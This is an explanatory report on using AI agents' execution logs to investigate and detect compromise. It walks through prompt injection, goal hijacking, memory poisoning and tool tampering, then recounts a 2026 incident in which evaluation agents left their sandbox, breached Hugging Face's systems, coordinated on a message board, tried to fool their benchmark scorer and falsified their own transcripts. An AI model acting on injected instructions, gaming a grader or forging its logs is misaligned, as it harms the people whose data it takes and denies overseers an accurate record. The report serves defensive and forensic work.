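# Using execution trajectory logs to detect compromised AI agents: storage costs and the limits of behavioural baselining

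## What an agent's execution log records and why investigators want it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out. Businesses use agents to answer support tickets, write code, handle purchasing and search internal documents. Some of the text the model reads comes from strangers, and an attacker can sometimes get the agent to follow an instruction planted in an email or web page. An agent is compromised when its actions serve an attacker because its inputs, memory, tools or model are no longer what the owner intended.

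An execution trajectory log is the ordered record of one session, meaning an agent's run from task to finish. It contains the inputs, the model's outputs, its requests to other software, the responses, and any changes to memory. Security teams want logs so they can find out what happened in a known incident and detect incidents nobody has noticed yet. For detection, they compare each session with a behavioural baseline, a statistical profile of the agent's normal behaviour. The subject became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

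### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The surrounding program sends the model a block of text with the owner's standing instructions, the task, and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named piece of outside software with specific arguments. The program runs the tool, adds its output to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the program hits a limit. Many agents also have a memory that they write to in one session and consult in later ones.

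Suppose a retailer runs a support agent with three tools, which read tickets, look up customers and send email. A ticket arrives about a late parcel. It also contains an instruction, in text that a human reader would not notice, to look up a particular customer and send the record to an outside address. In the first turn, the agent calls the ticket tool, which returns both the complaint and the hidden instruction. In the second, it looks up the customer and receives a name, home address and order history. In the third, it emails all of this to the outside address, and the mail server confirms delivery. It then writes a polite reply about the parcel and finishes.

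| What the log holds | Question it answers | In the support session |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, task and tool responses, as the model received them | What did the agent read? | The complaint, with the hidden instruction under it |
| Model outputs, with tool names and arguments | What did it choose? | A lookup of another customer; an email to an outside address |
| Agent identity, permissions in force, the person or agent behind the task | Under whose authority? | The support service account, acting on a stranger's ticket |
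| Tool responses and memory writes | What changed? | One customer record left the company; memory stayed the same |
| Model version, settings, tool descriptions | Which agent was this, exactly? | The configuration in force that day |

The phrase "as the model received them" matters because programs trim long histories to fit the amount of text a model can take in, so the model at turn forty may no longer have what it read at turn three. SC Media's advice to incident responders lists the trimming of a safety constraint among the common points where a run goes wrong. If the program had trimmed the retailer's rule against sending customer data outside the company before the agent wrote its email, an investigator would need to know that, and a list of earlier events alone would not show it.

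Authority is hard to record because the account that performs an action often isn't the party that requested it. A person's request may pass through several agents before one acts on it. SC Media proposes testing whether an organisation can take any agent credential in use and produce the whole chain back to a human within two minutes. Infosecurity Magazine adds that a separate policy layer should make and record each authorisation decision, with the policy version and any human approval, so that nobody has to rely on the model's own explanation of why it had permission.

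### What an ordinary server log misses

The retailer's customer database and mail server keep their own logs. For the support session, the database log would have one line showing that the support agent's account requested and received a customer record. The mail log would have one line showing that the same account sent a short message. The credential was valid, and the account had permission to make both requests. Neither line would show that a stranger's ticket had prompted them.

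The same problem recurs throughout *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance that the directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026). In one scenario, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. Because the attacker acts under a trusted identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection". Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a party with few privileges gets a party with many to act for it.

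In a second scenario, an insider outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. A log that recorded only the agent's identity would show nothing unusual, whereas one that also recorded the requester's name would reveal the misuse. These scenarios are hypothetical, so they show that such a gap can exist but not how often attackers use it.

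Server logs are still useful because they come from machines that the agent does not control, so an investigator can check the agent's log against them. For example, if the agent's log contains a delivery confirmation, the mail server's log should record the delivery. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this sort of cross-checking between independent systems. SC Media goes further and suggests sending agent records to the monitoring tools that analysts already use, arguing that nobody would end up watching a separate console for agents.

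### Four kinds of compromise and their traces

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published two catalogues of threats to agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks and gives a known incident for most of them. *Agentic AI* (OWASP, 2025) has longer definitions and worked scenarios. The four kinds of attack that matter most for a log leave different traces.

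Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads as data. According to OWASP, it works because agents don't separate data from instructions. It leaves about the best evidence an investigator could hope for, because the log shows the injected instruction word for word in a tool response, followed by the tool calls that carry it out. But this holds only if the log keeps content, meaning the text of arguments and responses. Metadata covers only which tools the agent called, when and in what order. For the support session, it would show "ticket, lookup, email", the same as for a legitimate session in which the agent checks an order and writes to the buyer.

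In goal hijacking, an attacker replaces the agent's assigned goal with their own, often through prompt injection. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made AI assistants silently leak data. In a log, goal hijacking appears as a mismatch between the task at the top and the tool calls further down. This mismatch can develop gradually. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker feeds small sub-goals into an agent's plan, each reasonable given the one before, until the agent has drifted from its original purpose. No single entry in such a log looks wrong, so an investigator would have to read the run from the beginning.

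In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false or hostile content in the store that an agent consults in later sessions. OWASP describes a travel-booking agent that, after repeated prompting, stores a rule that chartered flights are free and then books them without payment. The evidence is spread across at least two logs. In the log of the session that does the damage, the only trace of the attack is a retrieved memory, which looks like something the agent learned in the normal way. To trace that memory to the attacker, an investigator needs the log of the earlier session in which the agent stored the rule, and an identifier that ties the stored item to that session. OWASP also recommends keeping snapshots of memory for forensic analysis and so that operators can roll back to a clean state.

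Tool tampering covers changes to a tool, its description or a component it depends on, and it leaves the least certain trace of the four. If a tampered tool returns hostile instructions, the log looks much like that of any prompt injection, with the tool as the source. A tampered description leaves evidence only if the log recorded the description in use at the time, because the tool's name will not have changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a changed description can alter an agent's behaviour. In the worst case, a tool does its job properly but also copies the data elsewhere. The agent's log would show a normal call and a normal response, because the theft took place on the tool's side, which the agent's operator does not monitor. An investigator would have to check network records or the logs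 of whoever runs the tool.

### The case for recording everything

In the support session, the hidden instruction and the stolen record are two turns apart. In the travel case, the gap could be weeks. An operator who keeps only tool names, or only the last few steps before an error, is guessing which kind of attack will come. A stored copy of a tool's description is useless in thousands of sessions but may be the decisive evidence in one. Nobody can tell beforehand which session that will be, which is the main argument for full logging, apart from any legal duty to keep records.

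Official advice also favours detailed logging. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including internal processes, and list user prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. They also want a record of changes in identity and privileges, and of the information each tool retrieved. A shorter notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published on 24 July, calls for logging actions and outcomes, and for live monitoring. OWASP calls for cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter afterwards. NIST, the US standards institute, was at an earlier stage. The law firm Pillsbury describes a concept paper from one of NIST's centres on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic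 AI*, reports that two industry coalitions urged NIST to treat durable logging and clear attribution of actions as conditions for assigning responsibility when an agent fails.

All this is expert judgement. The joint guidance argues from scenarios and does not compare investigations that had full logs with investigations that had sparse ones. It also concedes that agent logs are large, often repetitive and loosely structured, and that much of the material may be unnecessary for oversight. It recommends storage-efficient methods that lose no critical information, but this assumes that the operator can tell in advance what is critical, which is uncertain.

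Infosecurity Magazine proposes a different way to reduce logging, by recording less about an agent that summarises public documents than about one that can move money. This is sensible up to a point, but in the purchasing scenario the attacker came in through a low-risk tool. If a lightly logged agent passes poisoned text to a heavily logged one, investigators may be unable to trace the text back past the lightly logged agent.

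### AgentTrace as a worked design

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes one of the more concrete designs for such a log. The software wraps an agent's functions at runtime, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent, and sorts what it captures into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers the agent's own function calls, with their arguments, results and duration. The cognitive surface covers the prompts sent to the language model, its completions, and any plan or reasoning it writes out. The contextual surface covers traffic with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access.

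The wrapper writes one event when a function call starts and another when it completes, or an error event if it fails. Every event has a unique identifier, a precise time, a trace number and a span number. Related events share a trace number, and the span number marks a single step. Spans can nest, so a database query sits within the function call that triggered it. In the support session, the hidden instruction would appear on the cognitive surface as part of the prompt, the decision to send an email on the operational surface, and the database lookup on the contextual surface. An investigator could use the shared trace number to view all three together.

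For forensic work, the details of the design matter more than the taxonomy. The wrapper stores summaries of arguments and results, and the cognitive records hold excerpts. A summary of a call to the email tool might give the number of arguments but omit the recipient. AlSayyad and colleagues also specify that a logging failure must never stop the agent. This is reasonable for a tool meant partly for debugging, but it allows an agent to act without leaving a record, which would help an attacker who could make the logging fail. They describe the overhead as low without reporting a measurement, and they do not test whether anyone can detect or reconstruct an attack from the records. Their conclusion lists forensic analysis and real-time risk detection as future uses.

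### Sequence and cause

AlSayyad and colleagues list "causality" among the properties that a log record should have, by which they mean temporal fidelity. Temporal fidelity is the more accurate term, because a log can show that the agent read the ticket before it sent the email, but not that it sent the email because of the ticket.

The inference is still easy in the support session, because the outside address appears only in the hidden instruction and the email, which makes coincidence very unlikely. Other sessions would be much less clear. If an agent read forty documents and then approved a refund it should have refused, one document, several together, or none might have influenced the decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents can act differently on identical prompts, partly because of randomness in the model, which makes it even harder to determine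 what a given input contributed.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but SC Media advises against treating this text as a reliable account of why an agent acted. It says that most production systems do not expose the model's internal reasoning, and that where a platform offers reasoning summaries, their fidelity to the actual computation is unverified. It recommends a "decision trace" instead, which records what the agent had available at each step, what it selected, and what came back. This is practical advice, not an experimental result, but the caution is justified because written reasoning is model output, which a hidden instruction can shape. The ticket could have included an instruction to note that the customer had asked for a copy of the record.

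The reasoning is still worth recording. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for it partly to flag discrepancies between an agent's stated intention and what it then does, a comparison that can be informative even if the statement is false. A log can show where a run diverged from expectation, but no field in it records which input caused the divergence. SC Media therefore claims too much when it considers the decision trace sufficient to show both.

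An investigator who needs to establish the cause has to experiment. Because the model's choices vary, the obvious way is to rerun the session many times with and without the suspect passage. If the agent sends the email in most runs with the passage and in none without it, the evidence that the passage caused the email is about as strong as it can get. The experiment requires the exact text the model received, the same model version and the original tool responses, which is another reason to store content in full.

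### Investigation and detection

An investigator already knows that harm has occurred and has only one session, or a handful, to explain. She can spend days reading every word and can ask for other records. A detector has no known harm to work from and must classify every session, nearly all of them benign, fast enough for someone to step in. A log can be excellent for investigation but poor for detection, so a successful investigation is weak evidence that the same log would have allowed anyone to raise the alarm in time.

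SC Media describes a simple detector that raises an alarm on any of four conditions: the credential comes from an unexpected environment, the agent calls a tool outside the list for its task, the volume of output is more than three standard deviations above the historical average, or the agent makes more onward calls to other systems than its limit allows. The support session meets none of these conditions, because the agent used its normal account on its normal server, called three permitted tools and sent one short email. Yet anyone who read the log and the ticket would understand within minutes what had happened. A rule against emailing customer data to outside addresses might have caught it, but such a rule could also flag legitimate emails, since support agents routinely write to customers at outside addresses.

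The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping full logs and using rules or behavioural baselines to detect anomalies. In the same guidance, they warn that an attacker using a trusted agent's identity can evade detection models tuned to normal behaviour.

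## What investigators recovered from logs in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents run by AI developers and by a British government institute took actions their operators had not sanctioned, in several cases inside other organisations' systems. The reports on these incidents are the best public evidence of what investigators can recover from agent logs. No outside attacker had hijacked these agents, so the reports show how well investigators can reconstruct an agent's actions, but not whether anyone could have spotted a poisoned document or memory in the same logs. The July intrusion at Hugging Face is by far the best documented of the incidents.

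### What Hugging Face rebuilt

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw. The agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access without knowing whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system and lists the underlying model as unknown.

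Hugging Face's investigators matched the company's own platform logs against some of the agents' logs, which the company had retrieved while fighting the intrusion. The agents' logs came from an outside code-running service that the agents had used as their base. The investigators found about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, according to the summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

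Much of the reconstruction relied on the outside logs. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a digest of the same document by the IT firm noze, gives daily totals that place about 4,900 of the actions on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered production. Hugging Face's production logs can have held few of those actions, so if the agents had wiped the outside machine, the reconstruction would have started halfway through the intrusion.

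The agents had encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the traffic found only a quarter as many secrets as the team found after reproducing the encryption key. Even with the key, the team deciphered most but not all of the encrypted material. An operator who stores every argument and response in full may therefore still be unable to read some of them.

The volume of events was another obstacle. Hugging Face first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but there was no manual reconstruction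 to compare it with.

Parts of the account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face remained inference. In its first notice, Hugging Face could not name the operator or the model. It was also uncertain what the agents had taken. One version of the timeline's summary, reposted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes five datasets holding benchmark solutions. In the version that Schneier quotes, the datasets' names and files only "suggest a connection" to such solutions. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected the duration, distinguishing the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days inside its own infrastructure.

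### What the agents' transcripts added

Unlike Hugging Face, OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' runs, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. In late July it gave access to two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts, and a copy of an improvised message board that the agents had used to write to one another. METR pieced together the copy's roughly 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, into more than 70,000 messages and files.

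METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, although Hugging Face's summary had referred to "the agent" in the singular. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found 9 that had received assignments it could trace through other agents to a single coordinating agent.

The closest thing to goal hijacking in the 2026 cases was agents taking on work that they had read about in other agents' messages and that their operator had never given them. To trace this, METR needed both the messages and the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. A poisoned memory would probably be harder to trace, because these agents often put their names on their messages and a hostile outsider would have good reason not to.

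The transcripts also led to a different account of the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read their reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted, but a count in OpenAI's technical report on the incident supports METR's reading. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that believed a task was impossible would have had little use for a solution sheet. The recorded actions fit either motive, though. The agents did download private benchmark files, and OpenAI itself describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal solutions.

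### Missing and false entries

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR estimated those and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of its working environment had wiped it. METR could measure this loss only because it had the message board as a second record. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that those transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the board's activity.

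OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could not show how many agents saw the board and stayed out of the attack. After METR questioned the selection, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, regardless of what they did there. METR could therefore report that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack.

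Some agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and they found a way to falsify them so that a transcript showed one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the transcript shows a command that should print REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but its automated search missed some, and a well-made forgery would be hard to detect.

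OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts that METR received, unless the graders and monitors read a different copy. METR guesses that a grader would have read the same kind of transcript. The cryptographic signatures that OWASP recommends would not have helped, because they prove only that nobody changed an entry after the system wrote it, and these entries were false from the start.

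OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it. METR saw agents try to delete messages and saw none succeed, but it could not rule out tampering.

### Agents reading agents' logs

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that models process. METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in credits supplied by OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved.

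METR reports that one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. It believes that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read that much in six days. The overall totals are therefore more reliable than the breakdowns by topic or the accounts of particular agents, which depend more on the analysis agents' judgement.

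The investigation was also only partly independent. OpenAI set the period it covered, supplied the data and could remove confidential material. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that its wish not to deter other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting decisions. METR also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident. As a result, METR could not rerun sessions to test what caused the behaviour, at least for the roughly 95% of agents that ran on that model. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including how the behaviour originated in training, could take weeks or months.

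### From the act to the notice

The accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face give the following sequence, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage, and OpenAI takes the affected server offline |
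| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, with the operator unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert draws OpenAI's attention to its agents |
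| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents about two and a half days after they broke in. The alert that started OpenAI's own response came more than eight days after the first break-in, and it concerned the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, four days after the attack ended, although the transcripts of its own agents already contained the evidence.

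Investigators made the connection by comparing records. According to OpenAI, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the technical report to describe several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, so a shortage of data does not explain the delay. In June, responders traced an alert to the right evaluation and found that it was using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not grasp the message board's significance at the time.

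Hugging Face had a milder version of the same problem. In its first notice, the company said that correlating security signals had exposed the intrusion. According to noze's account of the later timeline, several tools had raised signals, but nobody prioritised them correctly or connected them while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the signals were connected late.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents often stated their intentions openly. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it does not say how often the monitor flags harmless runs. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody acted on the one in June.

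### Three shorter cases

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual network traffic during test runs in July and contained the problem within an hour. Network traffic is harder for an agent to falsify than its own log.

The other two cases took much longer to come to light. An agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches by its models, the earliest of which had happened in April, at least three months before.

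These intervals run from the act to the notice, and discovery may have come well before the notice. The dates alone do not show whether an operator failed to detect the act because it left the evidence unread, or read the evidence early and took weeks to disclose it. Better logs would not fix slow disclosure. The four cases are also too few and too different for an average delay to mean much.

### Which incidents become detailed reports

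The published cases show what investigators can learn from good records, but not how often such records exist or what share of incidents investigators could solve from logs. Investigators can't write a detailed report on an incident that left no usable log, and they can't count the actions they failed to recover. A company that never finds out about a compromise publishes nothing.

The Hugging Face intrusion left unusually good evidence, some of it by luck, because the agents stored working files in public. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public repositories that its authors' automated monitoring found during the incident. It lists 544 objects, 510 of which were retrieved, including command output and stolen files. The uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes, roughly 8% of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, and even for that period the reconstruction is only partial.

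On 25 September, Forman, Kharlov and colleagues published a reconstruction that uses only public information. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports many agent behaviours that nobody had described before, including attempts to remove traces and a search of Hugging Face's internal Slack messages. Outsiders were still adding details two months after Hugging Face's timeline, which suggests that the official accounts were incomplete, even with the transcripts available.

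Much less is public about deployed agents that outsiders actually hijacked. Security researchers found the EchoLeak weakness and demonstrated it with a hidden prompt they wrote themselves, so they knew exactly what went in and what it caused. Their demonstration proves that the attack works, but it does not test whether a victim without that knowledge could have reconstructed the attack from a log.

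The Hugging Face case is also too large to be a good guide to less noticeable cases. Hundreds of agents took thousands of actions over several days, caused an outage beforehand and set off alarms at two companies. The log of the hijacked support agent would be far easier to read than 1,300 long transcripts, but nothing would prompt anyone to open it.

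## How much storage full logging takes

Investigators can only read logs that the operator kept, and operators may keep less to save space. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured how much data different agent frameworks leave on disk, in what they believe is the first systematic comparison of this kind. A framework is a software library that runs the agent loop so that developers don't have to write it themselves. With their benchmark, AgentFootprint, Yu and colleagues found large differences between frameworks doing the same work. This is partly because some frameworks save the same text many times, so a complete record of a conversation need not be large.

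### What AgentFootprint measures

Yu and colleagues gave eight frameworks the same tasks, tools and language model. Each run had an isolated workspace, and the test software listed the files there before and after to find what the run had added. The team made 1,061 runs, 509 for the main study and the rest to check the results with other models and settings. They set up each framework as its documentation recommends for sessions that must survive a restart, and did not tune any to save space.

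The measures that bear most on forensic work are:

- Retained bytes: everything that the run left on disk.
- Duplication factor: the volume of stored content divided by the volume of distinct content. A factor of 2 means that the average byte is there twice.
- Growth exponent: how fast retained bytes rise as a session gets longer. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of rounds doubles the storage. With an exponent of 2, it quadruples the storage.
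- Reconstructability: whether someone could use the stored bytes to rebuild the conversation history that the model had at a given step. A run that leaves nothing scores 0. Data with no record of the separate model calls scores 1. A record of each call without a complete copy of what the tools returned scores 2. A complete and exact record scores 3.

AgentTrace, the logging design that stores summaries of arguments and results, would probably score 2 on this scale.

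### Equal accuracy, unequal logs

In the main test, the agent had ten documents of about 60 KB each and answered five questions in a row. Each answer was a code hidden in one of the documents. The questions kept returning to the same document, with an instruction to read it again. Each framework ran ten such tasks three times.

| Framework | Correct answers | Retained per task | Duplication factor | Growth exponent | Reconstructability |
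|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 5.10 MB | 12.8 | 1.74 | 3 |
| AutoGen | 86% | 2.49 MB | 8.4 | 1.95 | 3 |
| InfiAgent | 100% | 2.12 MB | 1.8 | 1.15 | 3 |
| Agno | 99.3% | 1.15 MB | 2.5 | 0.98 | 3 |
| LlamaIndex | 100% | 0.93 MB | 4.2 | 1.88 | 3 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 100% | 0.33 MB | 1.6 | 0.73 | 3 |
| CrewAI | 100% | 0.32 MB | 1.5 | 1.20 | 1 |
| SmolAgents | 100% | 0 | n/a | n/a | 0 |

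The growth exponents come from a separate test with longer sessions.

LangGraph and CrewAI both answered every question correctly, but LangGraph left 15.7 times as much data. CrewAI's small log would serve an investigator poorly because it doesn't separate one model call from the next. The OpenAI Agents SDK is a better benchmark for forensic purposes because it kept a complete history in 0.33 MB. That is close to the minimum, since five readings of a 60 KB document already come to 0.3 MB. When Yu and colleagues cut LangGraph and LlamaIndex down to conversation history alone, each took up 0.31 MB and still scored 3.

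The conversation itself accounts for only about a sixteenth of LangGraph's 5.10 MB, but the rest is not all waste. Some frameworks save extra material so that a crashed run can resume mid-workflow or so that developers can trace faults, and an investigator might find some of that useful.

SmolAgents stored nothing by default, and its answers were just as good. Yu and colleagues also switched off storage in five other frameworks, and accuracy did not fall. A developer who judges an agent only by its results may therefore not notice that it keeps no log until someone needs one.

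Some of the variation in the main test may have arisen because some agents read more than others and so had more to store. To rule this out, Yu and colleagues replaced the model with a script that gave the same responses to each of the seven frameworks that store anything. Every agent then read the same three files, 182.7 KB of text in all, and received the same final answer. The amounts stored still differed 6.7-fold, from 188 KB for LlamaIndex, barely more than the text itself, to 1,254 KB for InfiAgent. Yu is also the first author of a paper on InfiAgent, though the benchmark results are not favourable to it.

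The ranking of frameworks by size was almost the same with two other language models, one of them a weak model that failed many of the questions. Sizes vary more widely in public data. Developers who enter SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair faults in real software, publish logs of their agents' work. Across 108 entries, the average log size per problem ranged from 6.6 KB to 10.6 MB, with no detectable link between log size and the share of problems solved. Developers choose what to publish, so the agents may have stored much more.

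### Why some logs grow with the square of the session

The simplest way to keep a conversation is as a list, with each new message added once. As configured in these tests, LangGraph, AutoGen and LlamaIndex saved a fresh copy of the whole conversation again and again as it went along. Suppose that each step adds *c* bytes. The first save takes *c* bytes. The second takes 2*c*, because it repeats the first step, and the save at step *T* takes *Tc*. The total is:

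*c* + 2*c* + 3*c* + … + *Tc* = *cT*(*T* + 1)/2

For a long session this is close to *cT*²/2, so a session twice as long takes about four times the storage. Saving each step once would take only *cT*. Repeated saving would double the storage for the three-turn hijacked support session, from 3*c* to 6*c*, and multiply it by about 100 for a 200-step session.

Yu and colleagues tested this with an agent that read the same 2 KB status file up to 200 times. By the formula, 200 readings should take 2 KB × 200 × 201 / 2, or about 40 MB, compared with 0.4 MB for storing each reading once. In the test, LlamaIndex stored 56 MB, AutoGen 102 MB and LangGraph 323 MB.

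Part of the excess arises because each round adds the question, the tool call and the answer, along with their labels, as well as the file. LlamaIndex's last snapshot of the 200-round session holds a single copy of the conversation and takes up 645 KB, or about 3.2 KB per round. With *c* at 3.2 KB, the formula gives about 65 MB. LlamaIndex's measured average of 56 MB is reasonably close, given a standard deviation of about 12 MB across runs.

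LangGraph still stored five times as much as this corrected figure. It saves a checkpoint after every "superstep", its term for one stage of a run, so a single round can produce several full copies of the conversation, including one after the model requests the file and another after the tool returns it. In the scripted test, LangGraph stored 3.24 times the original text when the script requested all three files at once, and 7.40 times the same text when it requested them one after another. The checkpoint database also adds some overhead. Yu and colleagues do not say how much of the 323 MB comes from each cause.

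The total was lower than quadratic growth would predict. LangGraph had stored 153 MB after 100 rounds, which would grow quadratically to about 610 MB at 200. Yu and colleagues suspect that the database consolidated some of the checkpoints. They tested only four session lengths, so they claim only that storage grew faster than the number of rounds within that range.

Long-lived sessions use much more storage than short ones. Ten identical tasks took up 95.2 MB when LangGraph ran them in one continuing session, compared with 5.8 MB when each task had its own. A retailer could avoid most of this extra storage by starting a new session for every support ticket.

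Another remedy is to delete each snapshot once a newer one exists, which would have reduced LlamaIndex's 56 MB to 645 KB. This preserves the evidence only if the newest snapshot still contains everything from the earlier ones. If the program trims old messages, or an attacker gets the agent to rewrite its history, deleting the older snapshots may destroy the only evidence. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids both the repetition and this risk by using an append-only list, which had a duplication factor of 1.0 in the 200-round test.

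### A production system

Real tasks can leave far more data than these tests did. Yu and colleagues measured a working InfiAgent system that prepares supply-chain quotes. The median task left 715 KB, less than most frameworks left in the main test, but the 90th percentile was 81 MB, and one task left 131 MB. They audited only eight tasks, so the 90th percentile depends on one or two large tasks and could be very different in a bigger sample.

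The 131 MB task made 184 model calls. The quote and other finished work took up 2.6 MB. The system had copied in a 42 MB workbook and 7 MB of reference material. The remaining 79 MB was files left behind by the framework itself, mostly a 48 MB raw trace and 30 MB of runtime logs. The history database took only 0.3 MB.

Deleting the trace to save storage and keeping only the small database could be a serious mistake. The trace may look like debugging output, but it may also be the only exact record of what the model read. In the controlled tests, Yu and colleagues rebuilt InfiAgent's conversations from its raw trace because its debug log cuts text short.

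The operator also reported accumulating about 56 GB of data from some 1,000 "rounds" of work. At that average, 10,000 rounds a day would produce 560 GB. A round does not correspond to a task in the benchmark, so the figure only roughly suggests that real workloads can produce ten or more times as much data as laboratory ones.

### What a complete history leaves out

The top reconstructability score is demanding, but it covers only the conversation. To verify it, Yu and colleagues recorded every request that the six top-scoring frameworks sent to the model in 18 runs, then rebuilt the conversations from the stored files. All 194 requests matched, including the message order, tool call arguments and text returned by the tools. The conversation contains most of what an investigator would want after a prompt injection.

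The system prompt, which contains the owner's standing instructions, was often missing. Yu and colleagues could recover it from the stores of Agno and InfiAgent. AutoGen, LlamaIndex and the OpenAI Agents SDK leave it in the program's code, and the LangGraph setup had no system prompt. An investigator looking into goal hijacking needs those instructions, and if someone has changed the code since the incident, the investigator must first find out which version was in use at the time.

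Closing this gap takes little extra storage. Thousands of sessions may share a system prompt, so an operator can store each version once and record only its identifier in the log of each session that uses it. The same approach would work for tool descriptions, which the reconstruction test did not cover and which an attacker can tamper with.

A complete history also doesn't show which part of it the model received at a given step. Yu and colleagues got the boundaries of each request from their own recording, and the stored files may not contain them. Agno, for example, sends the model only a limited window of past runs. A rule outside that window would still be in the stored history, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it. Recording where each request began and ended would take a few bytes.

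An automatic completeness check is not enough either. Yu and colleagues' automatic scorer gave a score of 3 to a test store from which they had removed the tool arguments. They knew of this limitation and confirmed the published scores by full reconstruction.

### Storing each block once

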